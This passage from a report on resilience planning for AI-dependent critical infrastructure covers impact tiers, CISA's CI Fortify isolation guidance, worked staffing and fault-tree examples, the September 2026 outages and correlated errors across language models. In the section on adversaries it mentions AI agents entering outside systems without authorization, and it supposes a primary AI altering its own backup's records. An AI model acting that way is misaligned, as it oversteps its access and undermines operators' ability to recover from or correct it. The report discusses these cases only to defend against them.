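Shelby gives the example of an AI assistant that answers customers' first questions. The firm still has a contact centre with enough staff to take over, so the assistant belongs in Tier 2. If the firm later cuts the contact centre to save money, the assistant moves towards Tier 1, although nothing about the AI has changed. The right tier also depends on how long the assistant is unavailable, which the matrix does not show. Staff who can handle the extra calls for two days by working late may not manage it for two months. A firm could fill in the matrix three times, for an outage lasting hours, one lasting weeks and one with no end date.

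Tier 2 has another weakness for anyone who wants a backup that depends less on AI. It doesn't distinguish components that staff could replace from those that only another AI model could replace. During the September 2026 outages, for example, an OpenAI customer would have gained little from a spare contract with Anthropic. Shelby's final step partly addresses this by having the firm assess each provider as a whole. A provider whose model supports several minor tools may matter more than any one of them, because the firm would lose them all at once.

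An impact tolerance usually states how long a service may be down. Shelby wants it to also state how wrong the AI's answers may become before the firm treats the AI as failed. For example, a firm might replace its rules engine, which flags suspicious payments by applying fixed rules, with a machine-learning model. If the firm scraps the rules engine and has no other way to do the work, the model is irreducible and belongs in Tier 1. If the model gets worse without anyone noticing, it may let suspicious payments through or block honest ones. Shelby advises the firm to watch for this, obtain assurances about the model, plan for its loss and perhaps keep a set of fallback rules up to date. The firm may also knowingly accept the risk.

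Shelby gives no figures for such a tolerance, so the ones here are invented. Each day the firm sends the model 200 new test payments known to be suspicious. A model that is working normally misses 5% of them, or 10 on average. The firm switches to its fallback rules on any day when the model misses 20 or more. By the binomial distribution, a model working normally would trigger a needless switch about once a year. If the model got worse and missed 10%, it would reach the limit on slightly more than half of all days, so the firm would probably notice within two days. A smaller decline, to 7%, would take about two weeks on average to trigger a switch. A stricter limit would catch that decline sooner but cause more needless switches, so the firm has to weigh slower detection against needless switches.

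Shelby argues that a fallback that is "documented but not resourced" is not a control. Firms often cite human oversight as their protection against AI failure. Shelby counts this as a control only if the firm staffs the manual path, the staff can still do the work without the AI, and they practise it often enough. Otherwise, Shelby treats the fallback as fictional and the component as irreducible, whatever the register shows.

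This seems right about plans that nobody could carry out, but it implies that a fallback either works fully or not at all. NERL's manual backup handled less than a tenth of the usual number of flight plans, which was still better than nothing. It would be more accurate to credit a fallback with whatever its present staff can deliver, so the operator needs a figure for how much that is.

The framework is qualitative and does not supply that number. Shelby accepts that a finer score would let a firm calibrate the boundaries between tiers instead of asserting them. The examples are stylised, and Shelby reports no trial of the method at any firm. Monitoring correctness is also much harder for a rented model, which the provider may change without notice, than for one the firm runs itself. Shelby wrote the method for finance in the UK and Europe, where firms already have impact tolerances to extend.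 A hospital or water utility may have to set them from scratch.

### CI Fortify and its Australian forerunner

Utilities have a more concrete starting point in CI Fortify, guidance that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) launched on 5 May 2026. CISA wants operators to prepare for a geopolitical crisis in which attackers target *operational technology* (OT), the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps and circuit breakers. Under the guidance, Cybersecurity Dive reported, operators should assume that telecommunications, internet, vendor and other outside connections will be unreliable, and that attackers will already have some access to the OT network.

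CISA sets operators two goals, isolation and recovery. Isolation means deliberately disconnecting from outside companies and from the operator's own business network while still delivering essential services. POWER's *CISA’s CI Fortify Initiative Signals a Shift* stresses that the aim is to keep delivering, not to shut down as a precaution. A law firm's account, Crowell & Moring's *CISA’s “CI Fortify” Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), lists four steps towards isolation:

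- Identify critical customers, such as military sites and lifeline services, and set the minimum level of service they need in an emergency.
- Work out which OT equipment is vital to meet that target in isolation, including everything it depends on.
- Update continuity plans and engineering processes so that the operator can run safely for weeks to months without vendor support, remote monitoring, cloud tools or the business network.
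- Follow announcements from CISA and the federal agency responsible for the sector, and set up backup channels for receiving them.

Operators should prepare to recover in case an attacker gets through anyway, by documenting their systems, keeping copies of critical files, and practising both replacing equipment and running it by hand. They also need to find out what recovery requires. For instance, a controller that must contact a licensing server before it restarts cannot return to service while it is isolated.

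Operators can seldom remove such obstacles alone, so CISA also asks equipment vendors to remove barriers to isolation and recovery, and asks the contractors who build and manage systems to help with planning and engineering. Operators should ask vendors which connections their products need and how to work around them. Red Sky Alliance's *CI Fortify Planning for Global Crisis* quotes CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, as hoping that manufacturers will eventually provide information about isolation during factory acceptance tests, the checks on new equipment before delivery. Buyers would then know how a product behaves offline before paying for it.

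The guidance is not binding, but CISA offers to assess how well operators could run in isolation. It had begun a pilot of the first few assessments when it launched the initiative, and POWER reports that infrastructure critical to defence has priority. CISA's regional offices, which play a key part in this work, had lost many staff. *CISA scraps 6 free cybersecurity assessments for critical infrastructure operators* (Geller, 2026) reported on 1 September that regional staff would stop offering several older reviews because of concerns about workload. The CI Fortify assessments were still going on three weeks later, and CISA planned to turn the findings into guidance on recovery, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Preps CI Fortify Recovery Guidance, Urges Testing*. Andersen said in October that a programme of tabletop exercises, in which staff talk through a simulated crisis, was nearly ready,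 according to MeriTalk's *CISA Readies CI Fortify Cyber Recovery Exercises*. Until the findings are published, there is little evidence on how many operators could run in isolation for weeks.

CISA modelled its guidance on *CI Fortify* (2025), published by the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber and signals intelligence agency. The agency says operators should be able to isolate their vital systems for three months while maintaining critical services, meaning those that Australians need to survive or that support national security and economic stability. It tells operators to put these services first, even if others suffer for a time. It warns that isolation will break business processes, and that staff will most likely have to manually do any automated task that crosses the isolation boundary. Some operators may struggle at first because of their staffing levels.

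The Australian agency says operators should be able to rebuild vital systems completely as well as isolate them, because an attacker may have compromised the systems before the operator disconnected them. The usual backup copies may also be untrustworthy, so operators need tested offline copies and spare equipment. The rebuilt service may differ considerably from the normal one and may involve manual work.

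In July 2026 the agency, CISA and other partners published more detailed advice, the Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026). Operators should express the target for critical customers in units such as megawatts or millions of gallons of water a day, and plan to isolate in stages. In one example, a fictitious electricity transmission company first cuts off remote workers, then remote access from its own premises, then all links to non-OT systems, then less important links to other OT networks, and finally everything else. The company decides in advance what will trigger each stage. Isolation has risks, since systems miss security updates and staff have to carry data on removable drives that may be infected. Operators whose services cannot isolate fully because they depend on the internet should strengthen the boundary around vital systems and be ready to rebuild those systems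 quickly.

Neither Australian document mentions AI, but a utility that can run for three months with no outside connection can also run that long without any AI it rents over the internet, whether an outage or a government order has cut off access. The three-month target is more than four times as long as the withdrawal of Fable 5 lasted. An AI model that runs on the utility's own computers inside the boundary could still give bad answers for the whole three months, so the utility would also need a tolerance for correctness like Shelby's.

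### A water utility with twelve operators

Choosing critical customers is harder for some services than others. Andersen told reporters that energy and transport companies with reduced capacity can choose which customers to supply, but that water systems are not designed to work that way. An example of an imaginary water utility shows what such a utility can choose instead.

The utility has 40 sites, such as wells, treatment works and pumping stations, and an AI runs them all. Without the AI, each site needs 3 person-hours of work a day, or 120 hours in total. The utility has twelve operators who each work 40 hours a week. The number of sites they can run is

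(operators × weekly hours) ÷ (7 × daily hours per site) = (12 × 40) ÷ (7 × 3) ≈ 22.9

The operators supply about 69 hours a day, enough for 22 sites. Running all 40 would take 840 hours a week, or 21 operators.

In WaterISAC's *(TLP:CLEAR) CISA Launches CI Fortify* (2026), analysts for the water industry give treatment and distribution as examples of functions that a disconnected utility must sustain. The two have to work together, because a pumping station is useless if the treatment works that feeds it has stopped. Suppose that the 40 sites form six supply zones, and that a zone gets water only if all its sites are running:

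| Zone | Sites | People served | People per site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Central | 9 | 90,000 | 10,000 |
| North | 6 | 40,000 | 6,667 |
| West | 7 | 35,000 | 5,000 |
| South | 5 | 20,000 | 4,000 |
| East | 5 | 12,000 | 2,400 |
| Hills | 8 | 8,000 | 1,000 |

The utility does best by running Central, North and West, which have exactly 22 sites and serve 165,000 of the 205,000 people. It then reaches 80% of its customers with 55% of its sites. If it instead ran about half the sites in every zone, which might look fair, it would supply nobody.

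That choice changes if there is a hospital in East. To keep East's five sites running, the utility has to cut off the 35,000 people in West. It can then supply at most 142,000 people, in Central, North and East, which is 23,000 fewer than under the original choice. It might be better to keep West running and fill the hospital's tanks by lorry, but only if the utility has arranged for the lorries beforehand.

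With West running, 18 sites in South, East and Hills have no daily operator. The twelve operators have 18 hours a week left over, enough for a one-hour visit to each of these sites. A pump that fills a reservoir might run on fixed settings between visits, wasting some electricity, though a leak could go unnoticed for a week. At a site that disinfects drinking water, a dosing fault could make people ill long before the next visit, so the utility would probably have to close such sites. Since a zone needs all its sites, up to 40,000 people would then depend on tankers and bottled water, and fire hydrants there could run dry. Before reopening a zone, staff would have to flush and test its pipes, because dirty water can seep into pipes that have lost pressure.

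These figures assume an outage lasting weeks. In an outage of a few hours, the reservoirs may hold enough water that nobody notices, and the operators need only make sure that the sites are in a safe state. For the first week or so, the same twelve people could run all 40 sites by working 70 hours each, but they could not keep that up for three months.

The estimate of 22 sites is optimistic over three months. It holds only if the operators have no other duties, the 3 hours include travel, and nobody falls ill or takes leave. With one operator away, the other eleven can run 20 sites and supply 150,000 people. If each site takes 4 hours because the operators lack practice, the full team can run only 17 sites and supply at most 130,000 people. Hiring help may also be difficult. The July advice warns that organisations compete for contractors, fuel and chemicals in a crisis, and if neighbouring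 utilities had used the same AI, they would be looking for the same people.

If the utility has lost trust in the AI and sees no end to the shutdown, it can hardly leave 40,000 people on bottled water. It could hire nine more operators, if it can afford them. It could also reduce the manual work at each site by installing devices such as float switches, which start and stop pumps at set water levels. If these cut that work to about 1 hour 40 minutes a day, the existing twelve operators could run all 40 sites.

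## Tracing what the primary system and the backup share

The water utility's plan to run 22 sites by hand assumes that its staff can enter the sites and check reservoir levels. Suppose the gates check staff badges against the same login service that the AI uses, and the reservoir readings reach staff phones through the AI's cloud account. If either the login service or the cloud account fails, the AI stops and the staff can't run the sites by hand as planned. The staffing figures don't show these dependencies. CI Fortify tells operators to list everything that their vital equipment depends on. To find shared dependencies, though, an operator has to make separate lists for the primary system and the backup, then compare them.

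### Working backwards from one output

A good place to start is one output of the minimum service, such as disinfected water leaving a treatment works. The operator lists what must work to produce that output, then what each of those things depends on, and so on. One group traces the primary system this way. The people who would run the backup trace the backup, because they are the ones likely to know, for example, that the paper forms are in a room with an electronic lock.

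The entries have to be specific enough to check, such as a named cloud region or cable duct, because "the cloud" will appear on nearly every pair of lists. Each match also needs a note of how long the backup can run without the shared item. The AI and the backup may both need mains electricity, but if the backup has a generator and two days' fuel, it shares that dependency only from the third day. If a supplier won't say whether it relies on something, it is safest to assume that it does.

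| Layer | Question to ask | Evidence that answers it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power | Which substation and generator feed each system, and how long can the backup run without them? | Wiring diagrams, and the log of the last run on generator power |
| Telecoms | Do the two lines share a duct, an exchange or a mobile mast? | Route maps from both carriers |
| Cloud region | In which region does each part run, including its login and data? | Region names in the account settings, and the provider's incident reports |
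| Identity and login | Which account, directory or certificate does someone need to start the backup? | A successful sign-in with the main directory disconnected |
| Time signals | Which clock does each system trust, and what happens if it is wrong? | Clock settings, and the maker's figures for drift without a signal |
| Licences | Does the backup have to contact a licence server, and when does its licence expire? | The contract, and a restart with no outside connection |
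| Suppliers | Who supplies the suppliers? | Contracts that name subcontractors and data centres |
| Data | Where do the backup's records come from, and how old are they? | A dated offline copy that staff have opened and used |
| Software | Which programs, libraries and updates do both systems run? | Inventories with version numbers, and the update schedule |
| AI models | Which model and version is inside each product? | The vendor's written answer, and both models' results on the same past cases |
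| People | Who has to be there to run each system? | Rotas with names, and the date each person last did the job by hand |

Cloud regions and login systems deserve particular scrutiny because products that look separate to a customer often share them. On 23 July 2026, some users of ChatGPT, Codex (OpenAI's coding tool) and the API (which lets other companies' software use OpenAI's models) had errors for much of the same seven hours. OpenAI (2026) traced the errors to failed network maintenance at an infrastructure provider, which disrupted traffic into and out of one region. Service recovered after three and a half hours, but the provider's automatic protection against malicious floods of traffic then caused a second disruption. A customer who kept the API as a backup for ChatGPT could have lost both each time.

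Four days earlier, cloud maintenance had made a regional database copy unavailable. An internal identity service relied on that copy, so for about an hour some ChatGPT users could not load their conversations and some Codex requests failed, according to OpenAI (2026). In another incident, a configuration update was incompatible with the version of an internal service already in use, and OpenAI reported login problems and other errors across ChatGPT, the API and Codex. In yet another, OpenAI found that a login path had too little spare capacity to handle a brief disruption, and that automatic retries made the overload worse. None of these faults was in an AI model, so a customer comparing models would have had no reason to look for them.

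The customer also has its own logins to trace. In ITPro's *What does disaster recovery look like in an AI-centric world?*, the analyst Todd Thiemann lists things AI agents may need to work again after a disaster, including service accounts (accounts that belong to software), API keys (the passwords programs use with each other), and the directory that holds everyone's identity. A manual backup often needs the same directory, because staff must sign in to see a phone list.

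Time signals and licences are easy to leave off a list of shared dependencies because they rarely go wrong. Many login systems reject a request if the clocks at the two ends differ by more than a few minutes, so a clock fault can look like a login fault and lock people out of both systems. Licences can expire unnoticed on a backup that nobody has started for two years.

The dependencies that suppliers share are usually one step beyond what the contracts show. Leach (2026), in *How AI is Reshaping Enterprise Resiliency*, warns that suppliers that look diverse on paper may still rely on the same model, cloud or orchestration layer (the software that passes work to the models). Leach, chief strategy officer of the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, recommends an *AI bill of materials*, which is an inventory of the models, versions, datasets, libraries and tools in each critical workflow.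 He also wants contracts to require prompt notice of model changes and incidents. Leach thinks AI is the best tool for compiling the inventory. That may be true, but someone should then check the inventory by hand and print it, because a copy kept only inside an AI tool can't be used when the tool is down.

The primary system and the backup may also rely on the same people. The engineer who would repair the AI is often the person the backup plan names to set up the manual system, and she can't do both at once.

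### Fault trees and minimal cut sets

An operator who finds twenty matches between the two lists still needs to know which ones could stop the service on their own. Engineers work this out with a *fault tree*, which starts from the failure they want to avoid and branches down into the events that could cause it. An OR gate joins events when any one of them is enough, and an AND gate joins them when all have to happen. A *cut set* is a set of events that together stop the service. It is *minimal* if removing any one of them would keep the service running.

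An imaginary ambulance service uses an AI model from supplier A to listen to emergency calls, judge their urgency and pick an ambulance. If that model stops answering, routing software sends the calls to a model from supplier B. If both models are down, human dispatchers take over, using a screen that shows addresses and vehicles. According to the service's plan, dispatch stops only if both models and the dispatchers all fail.

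Tracing turns up two more events. The routing software and the dispatchers' screen run in the same cloud region, and both need the same login service. Write R for a failure of the region and L for a failure of the login service. Write a and b for failures at the two suppliers, and m for a shift with too few trained dispatchers. Each way of dispatching fails if its own event happens or if L or R does, so the tree reduces to

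dispatch stops = (a or L or R) and (b or L or R) and (m or L or R)

Either L or R alone makes all three brackets true. If neither happens, a, b and m must all happen. The minimal cut sets are therefore {L}, {R} and {a, b, m}, but the plan included only {a, b, m}.

To see how much this matters, the service needs a probability for each event. Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Claude downtime* gives the companies' own uptime over 90 days as 99.64% for ChatGPT and 99.4% for claude.ai, which gives a rough guide for the two AI suppliers (a = 0.0036 and b = 0.006). The other values are invented. One hour in twenty has too few trained dispatchers (m = 0.05), the login service is down for about four hours a year (L = 0.0005), and the region is down for a little under two hours a year (R = 0.0002). If the events are rare and independent, multiplying the probabilities within each minimal cut set and adding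 the results gives roughly the chance that dispatch is down at a given moment.

| Arrangement | Minimal cut sets | Expected time without dispatch per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| As the plan describes it | {a, b, m} | 34 seconds |
| As built | {L}, {R}, {a, b, m} | 6.1 hours |
| As built, plus a third AI supplier, c | {L}, {R}, {a, b, c, m} | 6.1 hours |
| Dispatchers get local accounts that work without the login service | {R}, {L, m}, {a, b, m} | 2.0 hours |
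| Local accounts, and the screen runs on a computer in the control room | {L, m}, {R, m}, {a, b, m} | 19 minutes |

A third AI supplier is probably the most expensive change in the table, but it saves at most 34 seconds a year, while the local accounts save about four hours. In the last row, m is in every cut set, so further improvement has to come mainly from having more trained dispatchers on shift or fewer nights without them.

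For a large service, software can find the minimal cut sets from the tree, but it can't detect when two names refer to the same thing. If one team writes "single sign-on" and another writes "staff directory" for the same login service, the program will treat them as two separate failures, and the results will omit a cut set with one element. Someone has to check the names before anyone relies on the numbers. The numbers are also valid only if the remaining events are independent, and a flu epidemic, for example, would keep dispatchers home and increase calls in the same week.

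### The outages of 3 September 2026

The ambulance service's tree treats a and b as separate events. ChatGPT, Claude and xAI's Grok all failed on the morning of 3 September 2026. *Widespread AI outage underway* (Walker, 2026) called it unusual for all three to go down at once.

Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026) reports how Anthropic, SpaceXAI and OpenAI explained their outages. Anthropic reported errors from 6:23 am Pacific time and blamed an infrastructure issue, which was over by 9:16. Grok's outage began at about 6:30, and some of its services were disrupted for about three and a half hours. SpaceXAI said that its computing centre in Memphis, Tennessee, had an outage. OpenAI's problems started more than an hour later, at about 7:43. It blamed a routing error, which it fixed at about 8:17, though a further period of errors followed.

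Coverage the following day did not establish a common cause. The obvious possibility was a problem at a cloud or network company that all three might use, but Amazon, Microsoft and Google reported no downtime, and Cloudflare told ITPro that its services were operating normally. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* points out that the overlap could still be a coincidence or the result of a shared dependency that public status pages don't show.

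A link between the Grok and Claude outages is quite plausible. SpaceXAI apologised to its "compute partners" as well as to Grok's users. In May, Anthropic had leased all of Colossus 1, a Memphis data centre with over 220,000 AI chips, from Elon Musk's company, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design*. But SpaceXAI did not name the affected partners, and Anthropic had not said whether its outage was related, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI apologizes for outage that affected Grok and other 'compute partners'* (2026). Anthropic's errors appear to have started seven minutes before Grok's, but the outages could still share a cause, because the times on a status page depend partly on how quickly each company notices a fault.

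OpenAI's outage is harder to connect to the others. Some users suggested that people who had lost Claude and Grok rushed to ChatGPT and overloaded it. The timing fits, but OpenAI blamed a routing error and did not mention a rush of users, and nobody has shown that one caused the outage. If it did, this would be a shared dependency that no inventory lists, because the suppliers have only their customers in common. An operator with a second AI supplier could ask whether that supplier's contract reserves capacity for it when the first supplier is down for everyone.

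Coincidence is more plausible than it may seem. If outages at the two companies were independent, the uptimes above imply that ChatGPT and Claude would be down together for an average of about 2.8 minutes every 90 days. Their outages on 3 September overlapped for at least 34 minutes. If overlaps usually last about that long, one would happen by chance about every three years. Both companies also probably change their systems most, and carry the heaviest traffic, during American working hours, which would make overlaps more frequent. If Claude and Grok failed from a single cause in Memphis, only the timing of OpenAI's outage would have to be a coincidence.

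The one clear case of dependence that morning was Cursor, a coding tool that can use models from several companies. It also had trouble, and blamed the problems at Grok and Claude, according to IBTimes Australia's *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports*. A firm that kept Cursor as its fallback for Claude would still have depended partly on Claude.

For the ambulance service, a joint outage of both AI suppliers adds the cut set {S, m}, where S is the shared cause. If S took out both suppliers for two hours a year, the service could expect to lose another six minutes of dispatch. That is small compared with the 6.1 hours in the second row of the table, nearly all of which comes from the login service and the cloud region. A joint outage matters much more to an operator whose only fallback is the second AI supplier, because that operator would lose the full two hours.

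### AI models that make the same mistakes

Two AI suppliers can have separate data centres, owners and logins and still give the same wrong answers. This could happen if their models learned from much the same text, or if one company built its model on another's.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) measured how often this happens. It used results for 349 models from a Hugging Face leaderboard, 71 models from HELM, a collection of benchmarks, and 20 models that scored résumés. For the first two sets, it measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer on questions they both got wrong. For the résumés, it compared how far each model's score was from the true one.

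When two models both got a question wrong, they often gave the same wrong answer. Some pairs had an obvious reason to agree, such as two versions of Meta's Llama, one based on the other, which gave the same answer on 97% of the HELM questions that both got wrong. But a Google model and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, which were about 22% of all questions, and Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between the two. An operator who had chosen them as primary and backup could have assumed they were independent, because they had different names and came from different companies under separate contracts.

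Models made more similar errors when they shared characteristics and when they were more accurate, particularly when both models in a pair were accurate. This is a drawback for an operator who wants the two best models on the market. Those two may still be wrong together less often than two mediocre models, because they are wrong less often overall, but when they are wrong, comparing their answers is less likely to reveal it.

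An earlier paper, *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024), examined 160 questions that all 37 models got wrong, out of more than 12,000 in the benchmark MMLU-Pro. Even if each model had missed half of all questions, independent errors would have produced practically no such cases. Each of the 160 has nine wrong options. If the models had picked among these at random, about 23% of the models would have chosen the most popular one. Its actual share varied by question, spread fairly evenly between 23% and 100%. Random choice underestimates how much agreement to expect, though, because some wrong options are more tempting than others to anyone. The answer key may also be wrong for a few of the 160, in which case the models were right to agree.

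*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) has results that point the same way with other models and another subject, though it is not a strict replication of either study. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Such shared errors make voting less accurate. Fifteen models deciding by majority were right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one of the fifteen was right on 98.4%, but majority voting provides no way to identify which one. Weak models outvoting strong ones may explain part of the shortfall, but not much of it, because fifteen models that were each right only three-quarters of the time would reach about 98% by majority vote if their errors were independent.

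All of this evidence comes from benchmarks, most of them exam questions. An operator needs figures for its own work, which it can get by running both models on past cases with known answers. Suppose the primary is wrong on 100 of 2,000 cases and the backup on 120. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on about 6 cases. If both are actually wrong on 40, the backup fails on 40% of the cases the primary gets wrong, although it fails on only 6% overall. If they gave the same wrong answer in 30 of those 40 cases, a check that raises an alarm when they disagree would miss those 30.

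### Backup software that AI writes, patches or watches

A backup that contains no AI can still depend on the same AI as the primary system if one model wrote the code for both. People outside the companies can't easily tell how common this is. ARI's *The Invisible Backbone*, a paper that argues for treating AI as critical infrastructure, collects some self-reported figures. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, says that AI writes about 30% of the company's code. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, reports an average of 46% for its Copilot tool across all programming languages. Both companies sell AI coding tools and have no reason to understate the share. The figures also measure the amount of code AI writes, not the number of faults in it, and most of the code that matters to a water utility or hospital comes from other firms.

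ARI argues that a weakness in one model can spread to all the software built on it, because only a handful of companies make the models. This worry is sensible, but the share of code written by AI does not prove it. Human programmers also pick up the same mistakes from textbooks and popular code libraries, and some of Knight and Leveson's students seem to have made the same mistakes without any contact with each other. AI-written code might even have fewer shared faults than the code it replaces.

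An experiment like Knight and Leveson's could settle much of this, with models replacing some of the programmers. Researchers would compare how often two programs fail together when one model wrote both, when two different models wrote them, and when a model wrote one and a person wrote the other. If pairs from one model failed together much more often than mixed pairs of similar reliability, the model would be a common cause. The results would be strongest if the programs were written to a specification from real infrastructure, since shared faults in a classroom exercise could come from the exercise itself. Field evidence would also help, such as the same unusual flaw in products from unrelated companies, with records showing that one model wrote the code in each.

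Until someone has that evidence, the idea that AI-written code gives the primary system and the backup the same faults is a conjecture. The results on exam questions make it more believable, and they suggest that having a second model write the backup may help less than hoped. As a simple precaution, an operator can still ask the vendor which parts of each system AI wrote, who reviewed them and whether that person can explain them. It can also ask when somebody last fixed the backup without AI. If nobody has, the backup will run well enough when the AI is withdrawn but become a problem weeks later, when it needs its first repair.

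Patching creates a similar link. If one AI tool looks for flaws in both systems, both keep the flaws it misses, and if it writes a bad patch, both may receive it. An operator can install patches on the primary first and on the backup a week later, which allows time to notice a bad patch before it reaches the backup.

The effect of monitoring is easier to quantify. Suppose a backup develops a hidden fault once every two years on average. If a monitoring tool detects the fault and staff repair it within a day, the backup is out of order about 0.14% of the time. If the monitor is an AI tool that has stopped detecting such faults, the fault remains until staff next test the backup. With a test every 90 days, the fault lasts 45 days on average, and the backup is out of order about 6% of the time. The AI monitor can't stop the service by itself, so it never appears as a cut set with one element.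 But its failure makes another event in the fault tree, the backup being out of order, about 45 times as likely, which is a good reason to have something simpler monitor the backup.

### Accidents and adversaries

A fault tree with probabilities is a tool for analysing accidents, such as floods, rather than attacks, where someone chooses the targets. Two data centres a thousand kilometres apart are very unlikely to flood at the same time, but if one administrator's password opens both, someone who steals it can switch off both in the same minute. An operator therefore has to check independence from intruders separately from independence from floods.

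Engineers working on accidents rank the cut sets by probability and ignore the most unlikely ones, but an attacker looks for the set that is easiest to bring about. In the ambulance service, {a, b, m} accounts for 34 seconds a year when the failures are accidental. But someone able to block the connections to both AI suppliers can wait for a night when the dispatchers are short-staffed, and so doesn't have to cause m.

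To find credentials that reach both systems, the operator can export each system's list of accounts with administrator rights and look for names that appear on both. The lists should include software accounts. Leach puts these at 82 or more for every human account in most enterprises, so a search limited to staff would miss nearly all accounts. The lists should also include anyone who can reset a password, because the ambulance service's new local accounts would give it very little protection if the administrator of the old login service could change them.

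AI agents entered outside systems without authorization in 2026, so an intruder may be software, and it could be the primary system itself. If the AI that runs the service has an account with permission to alter the backup's records, an operator responding to harmful behaviour or a compromise may switch to a backup that the AI has already changed. One precaution is to have the backup fetch its own copy of the data with its own credential, so that the primary never has permission to write to it. Bad data can still reach the backup in an ordinary copy. Thiemann warns that after data poisoning, the deliberate corruption of data, restoring the most recent backup may bring the corrupted data back. The operator therefore also needs copies from before the corruption began.

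Measures against accidents may do nothing against an attacker, and occasionally they help one. Here is how four of them would work for the ambulance service:

| Measure | Against an accident | Against someone with the main administrator's password |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A second cloud region under the same account | Covers the loss of one region | No protection |
| A live copy of the address records | Covers the loss of the original | No protection if deletions copy across too |
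| Local accounts for dispatchers, with sealed passwords | Cover a failure of the login service | Protect dispatch if that administrator cannot reset them |
| A printed address book and a radio | Cover the loss of region, login and AI, but not a fire in the control room | Protect against anyone who is not in the building |

The week's delay before patching the backup is another of these measures. It protects the backup from a bad patch, but it also gives attackers a week to exploit a known flaw that the backup still has. If they are already exploiting the flaw, the operator would do better to patch the backup at once, or to disconnect it until the patch has run safely on the primary.

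## Choosing the kind of backup

A backup that has less in common with the AI is less likely to fail with it, but can usually do less of the AI's work. A printed address book and a radio would survive almost anything that could stop an ambulance service's AI, but dispatchers using them would handle far fewer calls. A second AI supplier could take every call, but many of the things that stop the first would stop it too.

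Spacecraft engineers face the same choice. NASA training slides (2022) list the usual remedies for a software fault that disables every copy of a program: separately written software, manual control, and a reduced "safe mode". An operator backing up an AI can also consider hardwired equipment or another AI.

### Five kinds of backup compared

Suppose the ambulance service receives 120 emergency calls in its busiest hour and has six trained dispatchers on shift. The workloads below are invented, but they show how much the options can differ.

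A contract with a *second AI supplier* covers an outage, a bankruptcy or a government order that affects only the first supplier. If the contract reserves enough capacity, the second model can take all 120 calls. But the two models normally share an internet connection and routing software, and the benchmark studies found that two models often make the same mistakes. A second supplier helps least when the operator no longer trusts AI for the task. Suppliers also update and retire models, so this backup changes even if the operator does nothing. Instructions tuned to the first model may work badly on the second, so the second model needs to receive a steady sample of real calls.

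A *small AI model run on site* keeps working when the internet is down, and no supplier can switch it off remotely unless its licence needs renewing online. A legal ban on using the model would still apply. It may make mistakes similar to the primary's, especially if its makers trained it on the primary's answers. The hardware limits how much it can do. For example, a server that can process five calls at once, at four minutes each, handles 75 calls an hour. Leaving the model unchanged protects it from a bad update, but it falls out of date as streets, drugs and diseases change. *On AI Safety and Security Technical Debt in Engineering AI-Enabled Systems* (Tukur, Adeyemo and colleagues, 2026) names such data drift as one reason hidden problems in AI systems are hard to detect. They are probably even harder to detect in a model that nobody uses for months at a time.

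*Conventional rule-based software* follows instructions that people wrote, such as a fixed list of questions and a table that turns the answers into a priority. It does not depend on an AI supplier, and if the table is small enough, engineers can test every path through it. It can still share computers, a network, a login service and address records with the AI. If a dispatcher asks the questions and the software finds the nearest free ambulance, a call might take four minutes, so six dispatchers could handle 90 calls an hour. Rules go out of date, and organisations can lose the knowledge needed to change them. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes a factory where the technician who wrote the control programs no longer worked. The last attempt to modify the code had stopped production and cost thousands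 of dollars.

*Hardwired or analogue equipment*, such as a float switch or a relief valve that opens when pressure rises, works through its physical construction. Neither of these contains software, so a bad update cannot affect them and an intruder on the network cannot reprogram them. They do need the same tank and pump as the AI-run system, and usually the same electricity. A float switch may do its one job for years, but switches cannot interpret an emergency call. At the ambulance service, hardwired equipment might be only a direct line that rings a bell at each station. Contacts corrode, sensors drift and manufacturers stop making spare parts, often without anyone noticing until the equipment is needed.

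*Manual operation* is the best backup for situations that nobody planned for. Dispatchers with paper maps and radios need no software, but if each call takes eight minutes, six dispatchers can handle only 45 calls an hour. Their skills also fade without practice, an epidemic can keep them at home, and they may be working from records that the AI wrote.

Dubber and Lazar (2025) argue for the last two kinds in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*. They want water and energy systems to be able to fall back to local human control, using manual signalling and non-digital copies of critical records. They propose this because of the threat from self-replicating AI cyberweapons, which remains hypothetical, but the measures would also help in an ordinary outage. They say the advice is old and that operators often ignore it because of the cost, the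 complexity or too much confidence in their digital safeguards.

| Kind of backup | Independent of | Usually still shares | Calls per hour, out of 120 | How it decays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second AI supplier | Failure or withdrawal of the first supplier | Internet, routing software, typical AI errors | 120, with reserved capacity | The supplier updates or retires the model |
| Small AI model on site | Internet, cloud, remote shutdown | Site power, local network, typical AI errors | 75 | The world changes and the model doesn't |
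| Rule-based software | AI suppliers, errors learned in training | Computers, login, records, specification | 90, with six dispatchers | Rules go stale and their authors leave |
| Hardwired equipment | All software faults, network intruders | Power, pipes, valves, the site itself | None (it can only raise an alarm) | Corrosion, drift, missing spare parts |
| Manual operation | All software, if staff use paper and radio | People, buildings, records the AI wrote | 45 | Skills fade and staff leave |

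An operator can use more than one kind of backup. The ambulance service could use a second supplier for short outages, which are probably the most frequent, and keep the rule-based software and the maps for everything else. The second supplier would then add convenience, but the service would still depend on the software and maps for its resilience.

### The Simplex architecture

A simple backup also lets an operator use an AI that nobody fully understands, provided that the backup can always bring the system back to safety and something hands over control in time. Lui Sha, a computer scientist, developed this idea into the *Simplex architecture*. His best-known account of it is a 2001 article, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose doctoral thesis Sha supervised, describes it as a way to combine two algorithms so that a system keeps the safety of one and gains the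 features of the other.

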